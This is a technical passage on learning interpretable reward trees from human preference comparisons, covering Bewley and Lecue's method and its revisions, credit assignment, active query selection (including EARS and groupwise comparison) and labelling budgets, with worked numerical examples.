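Splitting a leaf never increases the squared error, so the error can't be used to decide when to stop splitting. Bewley and Lecue grow the tree to 100 leaves and then undo the splits one by one, starting with the latest. For each tree size, they calculate the labelling loss and add 0.01 per leaf. They use the tree with the lowest total as the new reward function.

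In the example, the two-leaf tree has a labelling loss of (1.282 − 1.007)² + (0.842 − 1.007)² = 0.10, and the leaf penalty raises this to 0.12. A one-leaf tree gives all three trajectories the same return. If equal returns count as a predicted gap of zero, its loss is 1.282² + 0.842² = 2.35, plus a penalty of 0.01, so the goal test is clearly worth keeping.

The penalty on tree size limits overfitting and keeps the tree short enough to read. Bewley and Lecue found that the final structure was sometimes quite sensitive to the penalty's value, but they used 0.01 in all four environments to avoid picking the value that gave the best results in each. The absence of a rule therefore does not prove that the labels contained no evidence for it, since a slightly smaller penalty might have kept the rule.

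### Methods that Bewley and Lecue rejected

They arrived at this procedure after trying three alternatives. They first estimated trajectory quality with the Bradley-Terry model, using two standard fitting algorithms. Besides being sensitive to single mistaken labels, both algorithms tended to give most trajectories an estimate very close to 0 and a few an estimate several orders of magnitude larger, so those few dominated the leaf averages. This is possibly because such algorithms usually estimate exp(G) instead of G, which turns a difference of 7 in G into a factor of about 1,100. The least-squares estimates under Thurstone's model were spread much more evenly.

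They also tried a second regression, which chooses the leaf rewards that make the predicted returns match μ̃ as closely as possible. In the A-B-C example, this looks better than averaging because the gaps between returns hardly shrink. The rewards are 0.172 and −0.132, and the returns are 1.12, −0.10 and −1.01.

The problem arises in leaves that few trajectories visit. Suppose trajectory P spends nine steps in a corridor and one at the exit, with an estimate of 1, while trajectory Q spends all ten steps in the corridor, with an estimate of −1. The trajectories differ in only one step, so the regression attributes the whole difference to that step and sets the corridor to −0.1 and the exit to 1.9. An agent that stayed at the exit for ten steps would earn 19, although the best trajectory in the data has an estimate of 1. If one of the labels was a mistake, this large reward has no basis. Averaging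 gives the exit 0.1 and the corridor −0.005, and it keeps the predicted return of any trajectory of the same length within the range of the estimates.

The second regression was also slow. It fits all the leaves together, so the algorithm had to solve it again for every candidate split.

The third alternative skipped the quality estimates and used TrueSkill, which Microsoft developed to rate video game players from the results of team matches. Bewley and Lecue treated leaves as players, trajectories as teams and labels as match results. They used TrueSkill's support for players who take part in only some of a match to represent the share of time that a trajectory spends in a leaf. For a fixed tree, the rewards were robust and highly plausible. But a split replaces one player with two, so TrueSkill has to process all the matches again, which took on the order of seconds for each candidate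 threshold. At one second each, 320,000 candidates would take almost four days for a single split.

### The 2022 revision

In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) kept equal shares but changed how the tree grows. They tested the new version on simulated aircraft handling, where each step has 30 features.

The original algorithm chooses splits that bring the leaf rewards closer to the steps' shares. This is only loosely related to predicting the labels, since a split can reduce the squared error without correcting any prediction. The revised algorithm counts the preferences that the tree predicts wrongly and chooses the split that reduces this number most:

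errors = number of labels for which P(preferred trajectory over the other) ≤ 0.5

In the A-B-C example, the single leaf predicts two ties, which count as two errors. Splitting on the goal test removes both, and growth stops there because no further split can reduce the count. The original algorithm would have kept splitting and relied on pruning to remove the extra splits. The new count also doesn't depend on the size of the gaps, so shrinkage does not affect it as long as the order is right.

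The new rule improved the results on all three aircraft tasks. Bewley and colleagues also tried splitting on the Bradley-Terry loss, which accounts for the strength of each prediction, but this was much slower and more likely to overfit.

Both versions are greedy, meaning they consider one split at a time. With the new rule, the tree can stop growing too early if two tests are useful only together. For example, a person may want a car to drive fast on highways and slowly on residential streets. If the data are balanced, neither a test for speed nor one for road type corrects any predictions alone, so the algorithm adds neither.

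The second major change is that the algorithm now regrows the tree from a single leaf at every update during training. The original algorithm started each update from the existing tree. Because pruning removes the latest splits first, it could replace the first test only by discarding all the others, so a test based on a small early batch of labels could stay at the top of the tree for the whole run. Bewley and colleagues found that this locked in poor early solutions. With regrowth, the rules still tend to stabilise, because each new batch is a smaller fraction of all the labels. A disadvantage is that someone following the reward during training can no longer trace each version back to the previous one through a few splits and merges.

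Pruning also changed. At each step, the algorithm now removes the rule whose removal leaves the fewest errors, regardless of which rule is newest. Each leaf adds a penalty of 0.005. If the errors are a proportion of the labels, as in Bewley and colleagues' plots, an extra leaf has to correct at least five labels in a thousand to offset its penalty.

They also returned to the Bradley-Terry model for the quality estimates, this time fitting them by gradient descent, and found that this made little difference. In *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour*, Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023) give a further reason for the switch: it avoids the cap on labels and the bias that comes with it.

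Finally, the revised algorithm shifts the estimates so that all rewards have the same sign. The choice of sign matters when an episode can end early, because positive rewards encourage the agent to prolong the episode and negative rewards encourage it to finish. In the landing task, an episode usually ends because the aircraft has reached the runway, so Bewley and colleagues made the rewards negative. They also found rewards of the same sign easier to compare, although they did not test this with other readers.

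### When equal shares mislead

A few steps often decide how good a trajectory is, so giving every step an equal share can misjudge individual steps, and the method depends on averaging across trajectories. A state that good and bad trajectories visit equally often gets an average reward, and a state that mostly good trajectories visit gets a high one.

This fails when the data lack contrast. Suppose trajectory P, with nine steps in the corridor and one at the exit, is compared with a trajectory that spends all ten steps in a side room and has an estimate of −1. The corridor and the exit both get a reward of 0.1, so the agent gains nothing by leaving the corridor. More labels for the same two trajectories would not help. Adding Q, which never leaves the corridor, lowers the corridor's reward to −0.005 and keeps the exit's at 0.1. This lack of contrast is one source of causal confusion, in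 which the reward favours something that merely accompanied good behaviour.

Leaves with few steps are also unreliable. In one of the aircraft tasks, a jet has to chase another at a distance of 20. Bewley and colleagues found a leaf in the reward tree that contained a single step, in which the jets were more than 73 apart. The step came from the eighth-best trajectory in the data, so the leaf received that trajectory's share of the credit. The leaf for flying dangerously low was more reliable because it contained 30 steps from four trajectories, and the oracle preferred the trajectory from the neighbouring leaf in all 49 comparisons between the two leaves.

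Equal shares also understate brief events. Suppose a trajectory of 200 steps has an estimate of −2 only because of a crash that lasts one step. Every step gets −0.01, including the crash. If this is the worst trajectory in the data, no leaf can have a reward below −0.01, and an agent can make up for a crash by spending two steps in a leaf worth 0.005. A designer who cares about rare, severe events should check the size of the penalty as well as its sign. A hand-written rule for such events may be safer than a learned leaf.

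### Judging by endings and near misses

Equal shares also conflict with the peak-end rule, people's tendency to give extra weight to the most intense moments and the end. If two trajectories differ only in their last few steps, a person may strongly prefer one, and the algorithm will spread this preference over all the earlier steps too.

Bewley and Lecue tried to reduce the peak-end effect by looping the two trajectory videos side by side with no time limit, so participants could watch every part several times. Showing the videos together also avoided the bias that can arise when people see one option before the other. The researchers expected these steps to reduce the peak-end effect only partly, and they did not measure the effect.

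Bewley and colleagues later tested a related bias with an oracle that gave less weight to earlier steps. Both the trees and the neural networks still performed well, and the trees' performance tended to fall less as the bias grew. This is encouraging, but two of the three tasks last only 20 steps and the third at most 25. In longer episodes, the end is a smaller part of the trajectory, and dividing the credit equally would give each step less of it.

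Near misses are harder to deal with. A person may mark down a car that almost hit a cyclist, or prefer a robot that seems about to succeed when the video ends. Both judgements depend on something that is not in the recorded steps. A tree can capture part of such a judgement if it has a suitable feature, such as the distance to the nearest cyclist. Otherwise the algorithm attributes the judgement to whatever else those steps have in common. Bewley and Lecue note that methods which ignore people's expectations have still produced good results, but they consider a more realistic model of human judgement important future work.

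### Other ways to assign credit

One option is to compare shorter clips, as Christiano and colleagues did, so that each label covers fewer steps. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) acknowledges this advantage but uses whole trajectories. Its simulated labels are based on regret, which measures how far a behaviour falls short of the best possible one. The paper argues that such labels are closer to human judgements than labels based on a clip's total reward. It suggests that the greater difficulty of assigning credit over whole trajectories may explain some of the noise in its results.

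Other researchers train a model to estimate which steps matter. In *Preference Transformer* (2023), a neural network takes a whole clip as input and outputs a reward r_t and an importance weight w_t for each step. The predicted preference depends on the weighted sum Σ_t w_t r_t instead of a plain sum. The reward can also depend on earlier steps, so the network can represent judgements about the order of events. In *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (2024), Verma and Metcalf object that this approach makes the reward more complex and ties it to one type of network.

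Their own method can work with other reward networks. They train a separate model to predict what will happen next in the environment, and measure how much attention it pays to each earlier step. These attention weights, α_t, divide the predicted return G among the steps:

target reward at step t = α_t G

Equal shares are the special case in which every α_t is 1/T. For trajectory P, with a return of 1, a weight of 0.5 on the last step would give the exit a target of 0.5 and each step in the corridor about 0.056. The agent would then have a reason to leave the corridor even if the data did not include Q. The learned rewards need not match the targets exactly, because the algorithm minimises the usual preference loss plus a penalty for departing from them.

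Verma and Metcalf report that their method recovered 20% more reward on average than earlier methods on one set of simulated robot tasks and 15% more on another. The method assumes that the steps that best predict the future are also the ones people notice when they judge a trajectory. The experiments do not test this assumption directly, since the target rewards were hand-written functions. Like equal shares, the method's targets all have the same sign within one trajectory, so a serious mistake in an otherwise good trajectory can get a high positive target because it is important.

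*Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) weights each step by its similarity to steps in expert demonstrations. With a few demonstrations and a few hundred labels, this improved success rates on most of the robotic manipulation tasks tested. But the method can't be used for tasks that nobody can demonstrate, which is where preference labels are most useful.

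In *PAWS*, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) train the policy without rewards for single steps. They point out that a label constrains only the total for a clip, so a model can rank clips correctly and still be wrong about the steps. Their model estimates an advantage A(τ) for each clip τ, which measures how much better its actions are than the policy's usual ones. The policy then learns to imitate the recorded clips, with every step in a clip given the same weight, exp(A(τ) / λ), where λ controls how strongly the policy favours the best clips. With λ = 1, advantages of 1.135, −0.147 and −0.988 give weights of 3.11, 0.86 and 0.37.

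Taranovic and colleagues treat the steps in a clip equally, much as Bewley and Lecue do, but when training the policy rather than when fitting a reward. They found that their method worked better than existing methods on simulated manipulation and locomotion tasks. Treating the steps equally in training may help the agent, but it does not give a person a reliable step-by-step reward to inspect.

A reward tree could weight steps unevenly without changing the search for splits. The target for each step would be μ̃_i w_it instead of μ̃_i / T, where w_it is the weight of step t in trajectory i. But the tree would be harder to check. With equal weights, a reader can reproduce the reward in any leaf from the quality estimates and a count of steps. If a neural network supplies the weights, the reader can still read the rules but can't explain the rewards in the leaves without explaining the network.

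## Choosing which comparisons to ask for

The 400 trajectories in the offline FoodLava experiment form 79,800 pairs. Bewley and Lecue budgeted 600 to 620 labels for each task, about an hour of a person's time, so more than 99% of the pairs went unlabelled. Some labels would correct the reward function, while others would only confirm its predictions. Active querying uses the current reward function, or several candidates for it, to find pairs whose labels are likely to be useful.

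### Measuring what an answer would teach

Suppose several candidate reward functions fit the existing labels equally well. For a new pair of trajectories, each candidate gives a probability p that the person will prefer the first. Let p̄ be the average of these probabilities.

In 2017, Sadigh and colleagues proposed choosing the pair whose answer removes as many candidates as possible. The candidates start with equal weights that sum to 1. After an answer, the algorithm multiplies each weight by the probability that the candidate gave to that answer. The total weight therefore falls by 1 − p̄ if the person prefers the first trajectory and by p̄ if they prefer the second. Nobody knows the answer in advance, so the rule goes by the smaller reduction:

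volume removed = min(p̄, 1 − p̄)

If people never made mistakes, every p would be 0 or 1, and the best pair to ask about would split the candidates evenly between the two answers. Ten such questions would reduce about 1,000 candidates to one.

When people can answer wrongly, the rule can select useless questions. A pair gets the highest possible score when p̄ is 0.5, which happens whether two candidates predict 0.9 and 0.1 or both predict 0.5. In the second case, any answer halves both weights, so the candidates' relative likelihood doesn't change. Two identical trajectories always get the top score, because every reward function predicts 50% for them.

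Bıyık and colleagues proposed expected information gain in 2019, which separates the two cases:

information gain = H(p̄) − average of H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H(p) measures the uncertainty of an answer in bits. It is 1 when p is 0.5 and 0 when the answer is certain. For predictions of 0.9 and 0.1, the gain is H(0.5) − H(0.9) = 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. For two predictions of 0.5, it is 1 − 1 = 0. The subtracted term is the uncertainty that would remain if we knew which candidate was correct. It is large when the person would struggle to tell the trajectories apart, so the formula also gives hard questions lower scores.

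Neural networks have too many possible parameter settings to list as candidates. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained a small ensemble of reward networks and chose the pairs on which the networks' predictions had the highest variance. Predictions of 0.9 and 0.1 have a variance of 0.16, while two predictions of 0.5 have a variance of 0, so this rule also avoids the useless question. But variance and information gain can rank questions differently. Predictions of 0.7 and 0.3 have the same variance as predictions of 0.99 and 0.59, which is 0.04. The information gain is 0.12 bits for 0.7 and 0.3 but 0.21 bits for 0.99 and 0.59, because one possible answer would almost rule out the candidate that predicted 0.99.

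An ensemble also can't reveal an error that all its members share. If none of them has a feature for pedestrians, they may all make the same wrong prediction about a comparison, and the algorithm will not select that comparison.

None of these scores measures whether the answer will affect the agent's behavior. For example, two candidates may disagree strongly about which of two crashes is worse, so that comparison would score highly. A label would settle the disagreement but do little to improve an agent that already avoids crashing.

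### The optimistic rule

Bewley and Lecue give priority to trajectories that might be very good. For each trajectory i, their algorithm adds a bonus for uncertainty to the predicted return:

u_i = G_i + λ √(Σ_x N_xi² v_x)

As before, N_xi is the number of steps in leaf x and v_x is the variance of that leaf's reward. The constant λ sets how many standard deviations to add. This approach, called an upper confidence bound, comes from research on bandit problems, in which a gambler tries to find the best slot machine without spending too many coins on the others.

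In the example from fitting the tree, the person has compared A with B and B with C. Suppose there is also an unlabelled trajectory D with nine steps near the goal and one far from it. With λ = 1, the optimistic values are:

| Trajectory | Near steps | Far steps | Predicted return | Standard deviation | Optimistic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| B | 4 | 6 | −0.03 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
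| C | 1 | 9 | −0.34 | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| D | 9 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 1.14 |

(The last column comes from unrounded figures.)

The algorithm excludes pairs that the person has already compared, which leaves A-D, B-D, C-D and A-C. It adds the two optimistic values in each pair, giving 2.12, 1.62, 1.43 and 1.27. Then it subtracts the lowest sum from all of them and draws a pair at random in proportion to what remains:

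| Pair | Sum of optimistic values | After subtracting 1.27 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-D | 2.12 | 0.85 | 62% |
| B-D | 1.62 | 0.35 | 26% |
| C-D | 1.43 | 0.16 | 12% |
| A-C | 1.27 | 0 | 0% |

Bewley and Lecue give three reasons for this rule. It directs labels to trajectories whose returns are uncertain. It also tends to find return estimates that are too high, which are dangerous because the agent will seek out those trajectories. Finally, it collects more comparisons between good and very good behaviour, so an agent that has become mediocre still has a reason to improve.

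A drawback of this emphasis is that the algorithm selects fewer comparisons involving bad behaviour. If the reward function gives a good trajectory a low return with little variance, the algorithm may never select it for comparison, so underestimated returns are less likely to be corrected than overestimated ones. The size of a penalty may also be estimated from few comparisons, which adds to the trouble that equal shares already have with brief, severe events.

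The bonus can also mislead. All the steps of a trajectory get equal shares, so a leaf visited by only one labelled trajectory has zero variance. Time spent there earns no bonus, even though its reward has the least evidence behind it.

Adding the two values also ignores the difference between the trajectories. Suppose a new trajectory has eight near steps and two far steps, like A. Paired with A, it would have a sum of 1.96, well above B-D. But the current tree gives the two trajectories equal returns whatever the rewards in its leaves, so the answer to this comparison could not help set those rewards and could only show that the tree needs another test.

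### Keeping the comparisons connected

Every new pair must also include a trajectory from a pair that already has a label, because labels within separate groups can't show how the groups rank against each other. If the algorithm instead paired D with another new trajectory, E, and the person gave a label of 0.9, that label wouldn't show how D or E ranks against the trajectories compared earlier.

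Software would still have to return some numbers. If it set each separate group's average to zero, D would get 0.64 and E −0.64, which would place D between A and B without any evidence. The tree would then calculate its leaf rewards from these estimates, and a reader could not tell that a sensible-looking reward came from an arbitrary convention.

The trajectories and labels form a graph in which trajectories are points and labels are lines between them, and there must be a path between any two points. Connecting n trajectories takes at least n − 1 labels, so 100 trajectories need at least 99. With only the minimum, the estimated gaps between trajectories that are far apart on the graph are poor. If label errors are independent and have the same variance, the estimated gap between the two ends of a chain of nine labels has nine times the variance of a single label. Extra comparisons between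 distant parts of the chain shorten the path and can also expose contradictions.

Bewley and colleagues use a simpler method to keep the graph connected. Whenever the agent completes an episode, a person compares the new trajectory with several randomly chosen earlier ones.

### Why the batches grow

In the online setting, the agent keeps producing trajectories, so the algorithm must also decide when to ask for comparisons. The obvious schedule is to collect the same number of labels after every episode. With 600 labels and 100 trajectories, that would be six labels per episode, each for a pair chosen from all those available so far.

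This schedule concentrates labels on the early trajectories, because they are available for longer and have little competition at first. Bewley and Lecue show that, with random selection, the expected number of labels for a pair is proportional to

n / (m − 1) − 1

where n is the final number of trajectories and m is the position of the later trajectory in the pair. With n = 100, this is 9 for a pair completed by the 11th trajectory and 1 for a pair completed by the 51st. The early pair gets nine times as many labels, although it probably shows an agent that has hardly learned anything.

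Their remedy is to collect labels in batches and to include at least one trajectory from the latest group in every pair. Each pair is then eligible in only one batch. If a batch follows every 10 trajectories, the first has 45 eligible pairs and the tenth has 945. To label the same proportion of pairs each time, the batches have to grow:

k_b = k_max (f²(2b − 1) − f) / (n(n − 1))

Here k_b is the number of labels in batch b before rounding, k_max is the total number of labels, and f is the number of new trajectories per batch. With k_max = 600, f = 10 and n = 100, the first batch has 5 labels, the second 18, the third 30 and the last 115. The labels in each batch cover about 12% of its eligible pairs. The optimistic rule then shifts labels towards promising pairs within each batch.

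The drawback is that the early reward function is fitted to very few labels. The agent runs its second group of ten episodes on a reward fitted to five, and only 149 of the 600 arrive in the first half of the schedule. The designer also has to decide in advance when labelling will end.

When one person supplied all the labels online, it mattered when labelling stopped. Bewley and Lecue first stopped labelling after 100 episodes and let the agent continue training, both in FoodLava and in LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing. In both environments the agent did well on the learned reward, but its true return gradually fell. The decline disappeared when they spread the same number of labels over more episodes. They tried this in only one further run per environment, but the result suggests that designers should save some labels for behaviour that appears late in training.

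### Asking about imagined trajectories

All these rules draw comparisons from recorded trajectories, so the comparisons can't include behaviour that no agent has shown. If every recorded trajectory that enters a corridor also reaches the exit, no pair can show an agent stopping in the corridor. Recording more behaviour may be slow or unsafe. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) presents Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification (EARS), which avoids the problem by inventing the trajectories.

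In the first stage, one language model plays a stakeholder, such as a public health official, and another plays a facilitator. They receive a description of the task and of the data available at each step. They list objectives that people might have, discard those that the data can't measure, and write a Python function, called a feature, for each of the rest. They also estimate the lowest and highest total that each feature could reach in an episode. For example, a measure of lockdown severity that runs from 0 to 1 at each step could total between 0 and 192 in a 192-step episode.

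In the second stage, the program creates imagined trajectories by drawing a total for each feature at random from its range. Each trajectory is a list of totals, without any states or actions, and may describe something physically impossible. For a pandemic, a query might compare an outcome with few critical cases and a long, strict lockdown to one with more cases and looser rules. The two trajectories in a query differ in at most two features, because Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect such questions to be easier to answer.

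The program draws many candidates, selects the most uncertain pair, gets a label for it and repeats. The final reward is a weighted sum of the features, so a person can read both the functions and their weights.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried two measures of uncertainty. When they assumed that labels contain Bradley-Terry noise, they used the variance in the predictions of an ensemble of ten small neural networks. But the final reward is a weighted sum, so this measure may select pairs because the networks disagree in ways that a weighted sum can't represent.

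When they assume that labels contain no mistakes, they use linear programming, a standard method for finding the highest and lowest values of a sum under a set of constraints. Each answer excludes all the weights that contradict it. For a new pair, the program finds the smallest and largest difference in return, ℓ and u, that the remaining weights allow. The score is

u − ℓ if ℓ and u have opposite signs, and 0 otherwise

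For example, suppose earlier answers put the weight on avoiding critical cases, w, between 0.3 and 0.8, and the weight on avoiding strictness is 1 − w. Outcome 1 has four units fewer critical cases than outcome 2 but four units more strictness. Its advantage is 4w − 4(1 − w) = 8w − 4, which lies between −1.6 and 2.4. The advantage could be positive or negative, so the pair scores 4. If outcome 1 had only one unit more strictness, its advantage would be 5w − 1, which lies between 0.5 and 3. Outcome 1 would then be better under every remaining weight, so the pair would score 0.

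The score also depends on the size of the differences. A pair that sets eight units fewer critical cases against eight units more strictness would score 8, twice the score of the four-unit pair. But if the answers contain no mistakes, the two questions give the same information, because any weight that favours outcome 1 in one pair also favours it in the other.

### How well EARS worked

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on three simulations, each with two known reward functions as targets:

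- **Pandemic:** The agent sets lockdown rules over 192 steps. Both targets penalise critical cases, strict rules and changes of rules. The first also penalises tightening the rules when infections are low.
- **Glucose:** The agent gives insulin to a patient with diabetes over 5,760 steps. The first target puts health risks first, and the second puts more emphasis on the cost of treatment.
- **Traffic:** The agent controls a group of autonomous vehicles on a highway for 300 steps. The first target balances speed against safe distances, and the second is simply the average speed of all vehicles.

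The score was Kendall's tau between the learned and true rankings of 500 real trajectories. For comparison, a language model wrote a complete reward function directly, with one of two descriptions of the objective. The "realistic" description was like one that a careful person might write. The "detailed" description came from a language model that had seen the code of the true reward. EARS used either 2,000 noisy oracle labels or labels from a language model that had read the realistic description. The averages over three runs on four of the six targets were:

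| Target | Direct, realistic | Direct, detailed | EARS, oracle labels | EARS, language-model labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic, second | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Glucose, first | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Glucose, second | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Traffic, second | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

EARS helped most where direct prompting did badly. A language model can easily write code for average speed, so comparisons added nothing there. The first glucose target needs a trade-off between several quantities, and the model got that trade-off wrong even when given a detailed description.

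The other two targets were harder. On the first pandemic target, EARS scored 0.73 with oracle labels but only 0.32 with labels from a language model that was given the detailed description. On the first traffic target, direct prompting with the realistic description scored 0.27, and EARS with language-model labels did worse.

The scores with oracle labels may be too favourable. The true reward functions score real steps, so they can't be applied directly to an imagined trajectory. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore fitted a second model that maps feature totals to the true ranking, and used it as the oracle. They fitted it to the same 500 trajectories they later used for evaluation, so the labels contained information about the test data. Labels from language models do not have this problem.

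EARS also needed no more labels than methods that compared real trajectories. It learned from far fewer labels than a neural network trained on step-by-step data, and it usually matched or beat a network that ranked trajectories by their summed observations. But EARS used selected pairs and designed features, while those networks used random pairs and raw observations, so the comparison can't show how much of the advantage came from the selection rule.

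Another experiment suggests that the selection needs the features. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues skipped the first stage and drew imagined values for the raw observations, the scores on the two glucose targets fell from 0.74 and 0.71 to 0.44 and 0.07. They attribute the drop to the ensemble disagreeing most about irrelevant quantities, so that the program kept asking about them. They compare this to the noisy-TV problem, in which an agent that seeks surprises stays in front of a screen of static because it can never predict the next image. The explanation is plausible, but the final reward also had to use the raw observations, which could have lowered the scores under any selection rule.

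No people labelled imagined trajectories in these experiments. A doctor may be unable to compare two lists of totals, especially if one describes a patient who could not exist.

### Comparing groups

A query can also cover more than two trajectories. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface that arranges short videos of behaviour in a circular chart, with similar videos next to each other. A person can select two groups, move videos between them and say which group is better. If the groups contain m and n videos, the program turns the answer into max(m, n) pairwise labels, so that every video appears in at least one pair. In tests that used all m × n pairs instead, the resulting policies often got stuck in mediocre behaviour.

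The interface can suggest pairs of groups to compare. To score a pair, it divides the average ensemble variance between the groups by the variance within them, then divides the result by the ratio of the larger group's size to the smaller's. If the variance is 0.06 between groups and 0.02 within them, two groups of four videos score 0.06 / 0.02 = 3, while groups of eight and four score 3 / 2 = 1.5. The best suggestions are therefore pairs of uniform groups of similar size whose ranking is uncertain.

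In six simulated tasks, Kompatscher and colleagues compared three ways of using 400 questions. One simulated user answered questions about actively chosen pairs, another answered questions about actively chosen groups, and a third selected its own groups. Feedback from the third user led to a normalised final return 69% higher than feedback on pairs. Actively chosen groups gave a 41% improvement over pairs, but this was not statistically significant.

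The 69% figure has two caveats. The simulated user selected groups spread evenly from bad to good by their true average returns, which a person can only estimate by watching. It also supplied 690 pairwise labels on average, while the user comparing pairs supplied 400. When Kompatscher and colleagues had all three users supply the same number of pairwise labels, the normalised return was 0.92 for self-selected groups and 0.58 for pairs, a difference that was not significant. The return for actively chosen groups fell to about 0, significantly worse than for pairs. This is probably because the labels from one group answer largely repeat the same judgement, so they contain less information than the same number of labels from separate answers.

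Kompatscher and colleagues also tested the interface with ten people who use reinforcement learning in their work. Each spent 21 minutes giving feedback with pairs and 21 minutes with groups, teaching a one-legged robot to move right. They produced 87% more pairwise labels with groups, and 10.8% of these labels were wrong, compared with 12.8% for pairs. The trained robots' average return was 1,043 with groups and 648 with pairs, but ten participants were too few to establish a difference. Participants found groups more efficient but harder to use, and one of the most successful said choosing between two videos was quicker and less mentally demanding.

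### Ties and questions that are easy to answer

When a person has no preference between two trajectories, a program can use that answer or discard it. Bewley and Lecue's method labels a tie 0.5 and turns it into an equation that sets the gap between the two trajectories to zero. In the Bradley-Terry loss that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use, a tie counts as half a label in each direction, which draws the two returns together without forcing them to be equal.

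Their linear program treats a tie much more strictly than a preference. In the pandemic example, a tie between four units of critical cases and four units of strictness means that w must be exactly 0.5, whereas a preference would only show that w is above or below 0.5. A tie is therefore very informative if the two outcomes really are equally good, but people may also answer "equal" when the difference is small or when they can't decide. Two such answers can contradict each other and leave no weights that satisfy the constraints. An interface should therefore offer "equally good" and "can't tell" as separate answers, and the program should discard the "can't tell" answers.

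Difficult questions may also yield labels that do not reflect what the person wants. In Bewley and Lecue's survey, 62 participants ranked the four tasks by how hard they were to judge, and the ranking predicted where the method would succeed. The agents learned to land the spacecraft and to balance a pendulum, but failed to learn the true objective in FoodLava and in RoboCar, where a car must drive to a goal. Four tasks are too few to establish a general rule, and the imbalance in the recorded trajectories is another likely cause of the failures.

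Asking only easy questions can also teach an agent the wrong behaviour. Kompatscher and colleagues give the example of a robot that is supposed to walk. If people only say that standing is better than lying on the ground, the robot will learn to stand still. They also need to say that crawling forward is better than lying still, although this is less obvious. A good set of questions includes small steps towards the goal as well as clear successes and failures.

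### Active against random selection

The evidence that active querying saves labels is weaker than the formulas might suggest. Christiano and colleagues called their ensemble rule a crude approximation, and in some of their tasks it did worse than random selection. Bewley and Lecue did not report results without the optimistic rule. When Bewley and colleagues revised the method, they replaced the rule with random comparisons, which they found performed satisfactorily, but they did not test the two side by side.

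The experiment with groups raises a related doubt, since the same labels were more useful when the simulated user chose the groups than when the ensemble did. Kompatscher and colleagues also cite earlier work on data labelling in which people choosing examples from a visual overview could outperform an active learning algorithm. The advantage depended on how well the overview separated different kinds of data. Choosing examples this way was particularly helpful at the start, when a model has seen too few labels for its uncertainty to be a good guide.

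A designer with an oracle can easily test a selection rule by fitting the same reward tree to equal numbers of selected and random labels, then comparing the rank correlations on new trajectories. The test set should be random even if the selection rule performs better. Actively chosen pairs overrepresent difficult or promising cases, so accuracy on them does not measure accuracy on the agent's ordinary behaviour. In a project with human labels, it is therefore worth reserving part of the labelling budget for random pairs that are not used in fitting.

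## How many comparisons are needed and what readability costs

Researchers call a method sample-efficient when it learns from little data, but preference-based reinforcement learning requires three kinds of work. People have to label comparisons, the agent has to act in the environment to produce trajectories, and a computer has to fit the reward and train the agent. A method can need little of one kind and a lot of another.

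In one of their aircraft tasks, Bewley and colleagues trained two types of agent, each with a budget of 1,000 labels. PETS plans ahead with a model of how the aircraft moves, while soft actor-critic has no such model and learns only from the rewards it receives. PETS needed 200 episodes, and soft actor-critic needed around 50,000 to do equally well. The labelling work was the same because only one in 250 of soft actor-critic's episodes entered the comparisons.

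An episode in this task lasts 20 steps, so the PETS run took 4,000 steps and the soft actor-critic run took 1,000,000. But Bewley and colleagues had already trained the PETS model on 100,000 steps of random flying. If those steps count, PETS needed about a tenth as many as soft actor-critic. PETS does more computation per step, since it simulates 200 sequences of ten actions before it chooses one, but it still finished in 25 to 60 minutes, while soft actor-critic took nine hours. A person labelling during the longer run would spend most of that time waiting for the next comparisons.

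### Six hundred labels in four environments

In Bewley and Lecue's survey, about 60 people each labelled ten pairs per environment, so the other experiments also used 600 labels to match. Giving 600 labels takes an hour at ten a minute. Bewley and Lecue do not report runs with fewer or more labels, so their results can show that 600 are sometimes enough but not that 600 are necessary.

In the offline experiments, a "pilot" agent first trained on the environment's own reward function, and its episodes became the trajectories for comparison. Bewley and Lecue then fitted a reward tree to the labels and trained new agents on it:

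| Environment | Recorded trajectories | Oracle labels: true return | Survey labels: true return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 200 | Same as the pilot | Slightly below the oracle result |
| LunarLander | 200 | Slightly below the pilot | Slightly below the oracle result |
| FoodLava | 400 | Slightly below the pilot | Failed |
| RoboCar | 1,000 | Same as the pilot | Failed |

The oracle results are good, but the setting is favourable because the pilot had trained on the true reward, so the recordings included successful behaviour. A designer without a reward function would have to get such recordings some other way. Bewley and Lecue call their pilot agents somewhat contrived and suggest using agents that explore for variety instead.

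The number of repeats is also smaller than it seems. Each environment had five agents, but in the offline experiments all five used the same learned reward. The spread between them therefore measures how much reinforcement learning varies from run to run, not how much the reward would change with another set of 600 labels. In the online experiments with an oracle, each of the five agents had its own reward tree. The average final return was similar to the offline result, slightly higher in Pendulum and FoodLava and slightly lower in the other two environments.

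### The survey of 62 people

Bewley and Lecue advertised the survey to research groups in computer science and engineering and to personal and professional contacts without expertise in the field. In one week, 62 people responded, giving 620 labels per environment. In Pendulum, the ratings generally agreed with the true returns at every level of expertise, and more confident ratings agreed slightly better. Ratings from people with reinforcement learning experience seemed to vary somewhat less.

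The human and oracle experiments chose their pairs differently, so the failures in FoodLava and RoboCar do not prove that people's labels are worse than an oracle's. With the oracle, the algorithm updated the tree after every 60 labels and used it to select the next pairs. Updating the tree during the survey would have been technically complicated, so participants labelled pairs drawn at random. Bewley and Lecue think that active selection would probably have improved the results.

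At least 379 of the 1,000 recorded RoboCar trajectories had no influence on the reward. The comparisons have to stay connected, so 620 labels can cover at most 621 trajectories.

FoodLava's later success used 600 online labels from one of the authors. It was only a single run, but it suggests that the choice of trajectories can matter as much as the number of labels.

### Three aircraft tasks

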